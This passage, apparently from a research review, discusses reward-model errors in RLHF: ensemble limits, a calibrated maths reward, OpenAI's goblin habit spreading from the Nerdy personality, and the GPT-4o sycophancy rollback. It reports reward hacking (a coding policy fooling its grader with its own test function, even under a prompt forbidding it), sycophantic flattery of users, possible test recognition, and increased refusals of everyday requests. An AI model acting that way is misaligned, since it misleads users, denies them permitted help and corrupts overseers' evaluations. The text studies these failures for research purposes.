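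Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all ensemble members can't be detected from their scores alone. If every member gives an answer a score of 2, its true quality could be 2, or it could be 0 with every member overrating it by 2. The scores and the disagreement between members are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or extra assumptions. The same reasoning applies to SAVE when it relabels answers using its own scores.

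Choosing the highest-scoring answer then magnifies the error. If the average error is roughly normal with variance v, the score of the answer chosen from K candidates is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With 16 candidates, this limit is 2.35 for one model, 1.94 for the correlated ensemble and 1.05 for the uncorrelated one. The actual error may be smaller, but these limits show why diversity among the models matters more than their number.

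Afrin and Shihab tested the theory with simulated errors in 120 settings and with five models from three families, using a separate Llama-family model to stand in for true quality. They report that the results supported the theory but also showed that disagreement within the ensemble is a limited warning sign under heavier search. The stand-in's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so an audit can make the ensemble seem worse than it is. Using two stand-ins with independent errors, ideally an exact check and a separate judge, solves this problem, but it doesn't help if a stand-in shares the ensemble's mistakes.

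Newer methods are designed to express uncertainty without combining separate scores by hand. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward model predict a distribution of rewards, from which the developer derives a cautious one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses uncertainty in GRPO and compares its estimates with those of ensembles and other methods. The comparison measures each method's errors on the half of each original test set where that method's uncertainty is lowest, so it can't show whether the estimates stay useful on answers that the policy learns to write later.

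### A calibrated reward checked on the policy's answers

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran that kind of check during training. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built the reward model, so independent replication matters. The reward model adds a trained output layer to Qwen3.8-27B. It takes a maths problem and an answer, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text. It never receives the reference solution.

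The two options in its question are "correct" and "incorrect", and their order could influence the result. The researchers therefore ask the question in both orders and average the two probabilities of "correct". The average, p, then goes through a two-parameter correction called Platt scaling:

reward = sigmoid(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to 1,024 labelled maths answers from four other language models, then kept both values fixed throughout training. A raw probability of 80% becomes 71%, and 50% becomes 36%. Because a is positive, the correction never changes which answer ranks higher, so it can fix misplaced confidence but not a wrong ranking.

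The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 25,600 answers per run. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right but did not use this in the reward. For comparison, they trained another policy with a judge that was built on the same Qwen3.8-27B model and read the probabilities of the option letters directly. This judge used the same prompt, order averaging and calibration procedure.

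| Reward | Calibration error on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Option-letter judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Exact answer check | – | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward's error was about half that of the option-letter judge. Both used order averaging and calibration, so the difference comes from the trained output layer and the changes that its training made to the model. Without order averaging, the judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on a set of answers from other models, while the decision reward lost at most 0.8.

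The decision reward slightly underestimated the policy's true accuracy throughout training, averaging 4 to 6 points below it. This is encouraging, but the test lasted only 100 steps, and the mismatch that Wang, Du and colleagues measured between training reward and gold reward grew over hundreds of steps.

Better calibration also didn't clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point lead over the option-letter judge has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1 points. In 57% of groups, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately couldn't help there. The results come from one run per reward, on mathematics only, with a reward model far larger than the policy.

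### When the calibration stopped holding

Agnihotri and Kapoor found that the reward model was clearly overconfident in a separate 50-step run, which trained the policy on 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and its calibration error was 0.11. The trained policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with exact checks, though that difference could be due to chance.

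A change in the success rate probably explains much of the overconfidence. The value of b partly reflects how often answers in the calibration data were correct, so a fixed b will tend to make the reward too low when the success rate rises and too high when it falls. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. On the full training set, the starting policy solved about 69% of problems in at least half of its attempts, and the reward was too low. On the hard problems, the policy was correct far less often, and the reward was too high.

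A small number of new labels can reduce this error. The maths calibration also transferred poorly to programming answers, but refitting its two parameters on 100 labelled answers reduced the calibration error there from 0.142 to 0.090. The researchers suggest doing the same with about 100 hard maths answers but have not tested it.

A random sample of 100 answers could also reveal the original problem. At a true accuracy of 17%, the share of correct answers in the sample has a standard error of about 4 points, so an 11-point gap would usually stand out, but the 4-to-6-point gap on the full training set often would not. The sample could miss rare overrated answers, so a developer should label some of the highest-scoring answers separately.

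Those labels also help the developer decide what to do next. If the reward still ranks right answers above wrong ones, refitting two parameters may be enough. If it no longer does, the developer needs to retrain it on new judgements. On the hard problems, the reward still usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, but less reliably, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.956 on the full training set. For tasks without an answer key, such as the condolence letter, people would have to supply these labels, and they may disagree about what counts as right.

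## A reward for one ChatGPT personality that spread to other answers

Most evidence on errors in learned rewards comes from experiments with small policies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a rare account of a reward going wrong in a widely used product. ChatGPT had begun to use goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant only for Nerdy, one of the chatbot's optional personalities.

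### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

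The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy had its own system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's message, which told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and not to treat weighty subjects too solemnly. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

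OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Based on these figures, that alone should have removed about two thirds of the mentions, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did use the words less afterward. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, used them more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

Employees noticed the creatures while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. To suppress them, the company instructed the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly called for it. Wired reported on this instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

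### The audit of the Nerdy reward

The concentration in Nerdy could have causes other than a reward. A playful prompt encourages playful metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex to examine answers the policy had generated during reinforcement learning, comparing the rewards for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers to the same task without those words.

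Suppose the policy writes four explanations of why a program never stops running. The two that mention a goblin score 0.8 and 0.7, and the two without one score 0.7 and 0.6. The goblin answers score 0.1 higher on average. Comparing only answers to the same task avoids a misleading result if the reward scores every answer about games highly.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the advantage was. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature answers. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creature answers only about 1% of the time. Even a small advantage could matter, because in the ideal KL-penalised policy the odds of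 an overrated answer grow exponentially with the reward error.

The audit can't show whether the reward responded to the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A more direct test would replace "a stubborn little goblin" with "a stubborn little problem" and score the otherwise unchanged answer again. OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. The policy would learn to write about goblins whether the reward favoured the words or the playfulness that came with them, but the remedy might differ.

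It's also possible that the reward scored most individual answers correctly. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. A reward that scores each answer separately can't detect that the same joke appeared in the last 20 conversations, and neither can a rater who compares two answers at a time. The error would then be that the reward leaves out the downside of repetition.

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the reward. Nerdiness can't be checked exactly, so the scores probably came from a trained model, which could have been a scalar reward model or a judge following written criteria. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, whom OpenAI's account doesn't mention. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the preference for creatures came from raters, the instructions given to a judge, or the underlying model.

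### Reward error, transfer and reuse

The account describes three separate steps, each with its own evidence and remedy.

| Step | OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI's remedy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error: the Nerdy reward favours creature words under the Nerdy prompt | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Removed the reward |
| Transfer: the policy uses the words under other prompts too | Mentions rose in similar proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | None aimed directly at transfer |
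| Reuse: the policy's answers become training data | Many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's data | Filtered out examples with creature words |

Only transfer and reuse concern a shift between training and deployment. The reward error arose under the Nerdy prompt, the condition the reward was made for. OpenAI applied the reward only there, so it never scored ordinary answers. The case therefore differs from the usual distribution-shift bias, in which a reward scores material unlike its training data. Here, a habit rewarded under the Nerdy prompt also appeared in the policy's answers to new prompts.

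To test for transfer, OpenAI tracked how often the policy mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin had tripled from 2% to 6%, the share of other answers with one might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06%. An increase that small is easy to miss when reading only a few answers. But 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses didn't use the Nerdy personality, so even a low rate among them could add up to many answers with goblins.

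If training raised the log-odds of rare words by the same amount under every prompt, we would expect their frequencies to grow by the same proportion. This pattern doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward caused both increases, since another reward in the same run could have contributed. Training a second policy without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer.

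Reuse could then strengthen the habit without any further reward. OpenAI uses some answers written during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If those answers contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

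Later rewards also have more opportunities to reinforce a habit that is already common, as with the worthless answers in the experiments by Lyu, Zhao and Qin. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from transfer during reinforcement learning and how much came from reused answers.

### What makes a habit spread

Partly in response to the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some habits stay with the prompt used in training and others spread. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours under 15 system prompts each. One behaviour was mentioning goblins. For each of the resulting 120 models, they measured

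narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

After learning the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. The gap for Llama was 9.6 points.

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes what the two personas share, and the habit spreads to other prompts. To measure closeness, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged the hidden states at the last input token, and compared that average with the one from runs without an added system prompt. Prompts further from the default led to narrower habits, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

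This only partly explains what happened in ChatGPT. Under the Playful Mentor prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the goblin habit had a narrowness of 61.9 points, so it spread far less than under the generic prompt. The results may differ from ChatGPT's because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, while OpenAI taught it by reinforcement learning. Earlier training also matters. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and later taught it sycophancy under other prompts, the sycophancy had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. ChatGPT's models have a much longer training history than these.

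The study also tests a way to stop transfer. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point under the default prompt, while the training itself uses a different prompt:

loss = training loss under the training prompt + KL(starting model, trained model) under the default prompt.

With this penalty, Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but in only 4.5% under the others.

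A reinforcement learning test used coding problems with a grader that the policy could fool by supplying its own test function. After training with ordinary GRPO, the policy cheated on 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With a version of the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% of answers under any of the four prompts tested. Its accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs.

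In the coding test, the penalty suppressed cheating even under the training prompt, so with a personality reward it might also suppress the style where the developer wants it. The penalty also preserves whatever the starting model does by default. If reused answers have already taught that model to write about goblins, the penalty will help to keep that habit.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, a year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

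According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the policy toward them.

Changing the weights of a reward's components can make the reward worse in this way, even if the components themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and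 newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have contributed to the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

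Those user results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. If users reward flattery in the moment, a policy trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts such ratings. The gold judge that shared a training judge's weaknesses failed in a similar way. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

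The sycophantic update changed ChatGPT's default behaviour directly, whereas the goblins spread from one personality to others. There is also less evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's account of the rollback includes no audit of rewards on matched answers and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

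### Training that is meant to transfer

Good behaviour has to spread beyond the training prompts, because a developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried to produce this kind of transfer deliberately in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study that OpenAI published in June 2026.

The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with synthetic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power. The policy trained with the synthetic conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health that were not part of the training, and its average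 score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three.

In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The policy still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a type of control experiment that the goblin report lacks. They trained another policy on the same conversations from many domains but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This policy did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait rewards led to significant improvements on seven. The trait rewards therefore caused the transfer, rather than exposure to the conversations alone.

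The trained behaviour also persisted when a prompt worked against it. Instructions to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison policy's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained policy's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Harmful behaviour can also persist, as in the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where cheating continued under a prompt that forbade it.

The gains should be interpreted with caution because all the researchers work at OpenAI and many of the tests are internal. The policy might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better on them. It improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, which should be harder to recognise, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points.

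The training also raised the policy's refusal rate, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where some refusals are appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the policy still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both policies answered. But refusing everyday requests was not one of the 15 traits, so a developer who wants good behaviour to spread also needs to check ordinary conversations for unintended changes.
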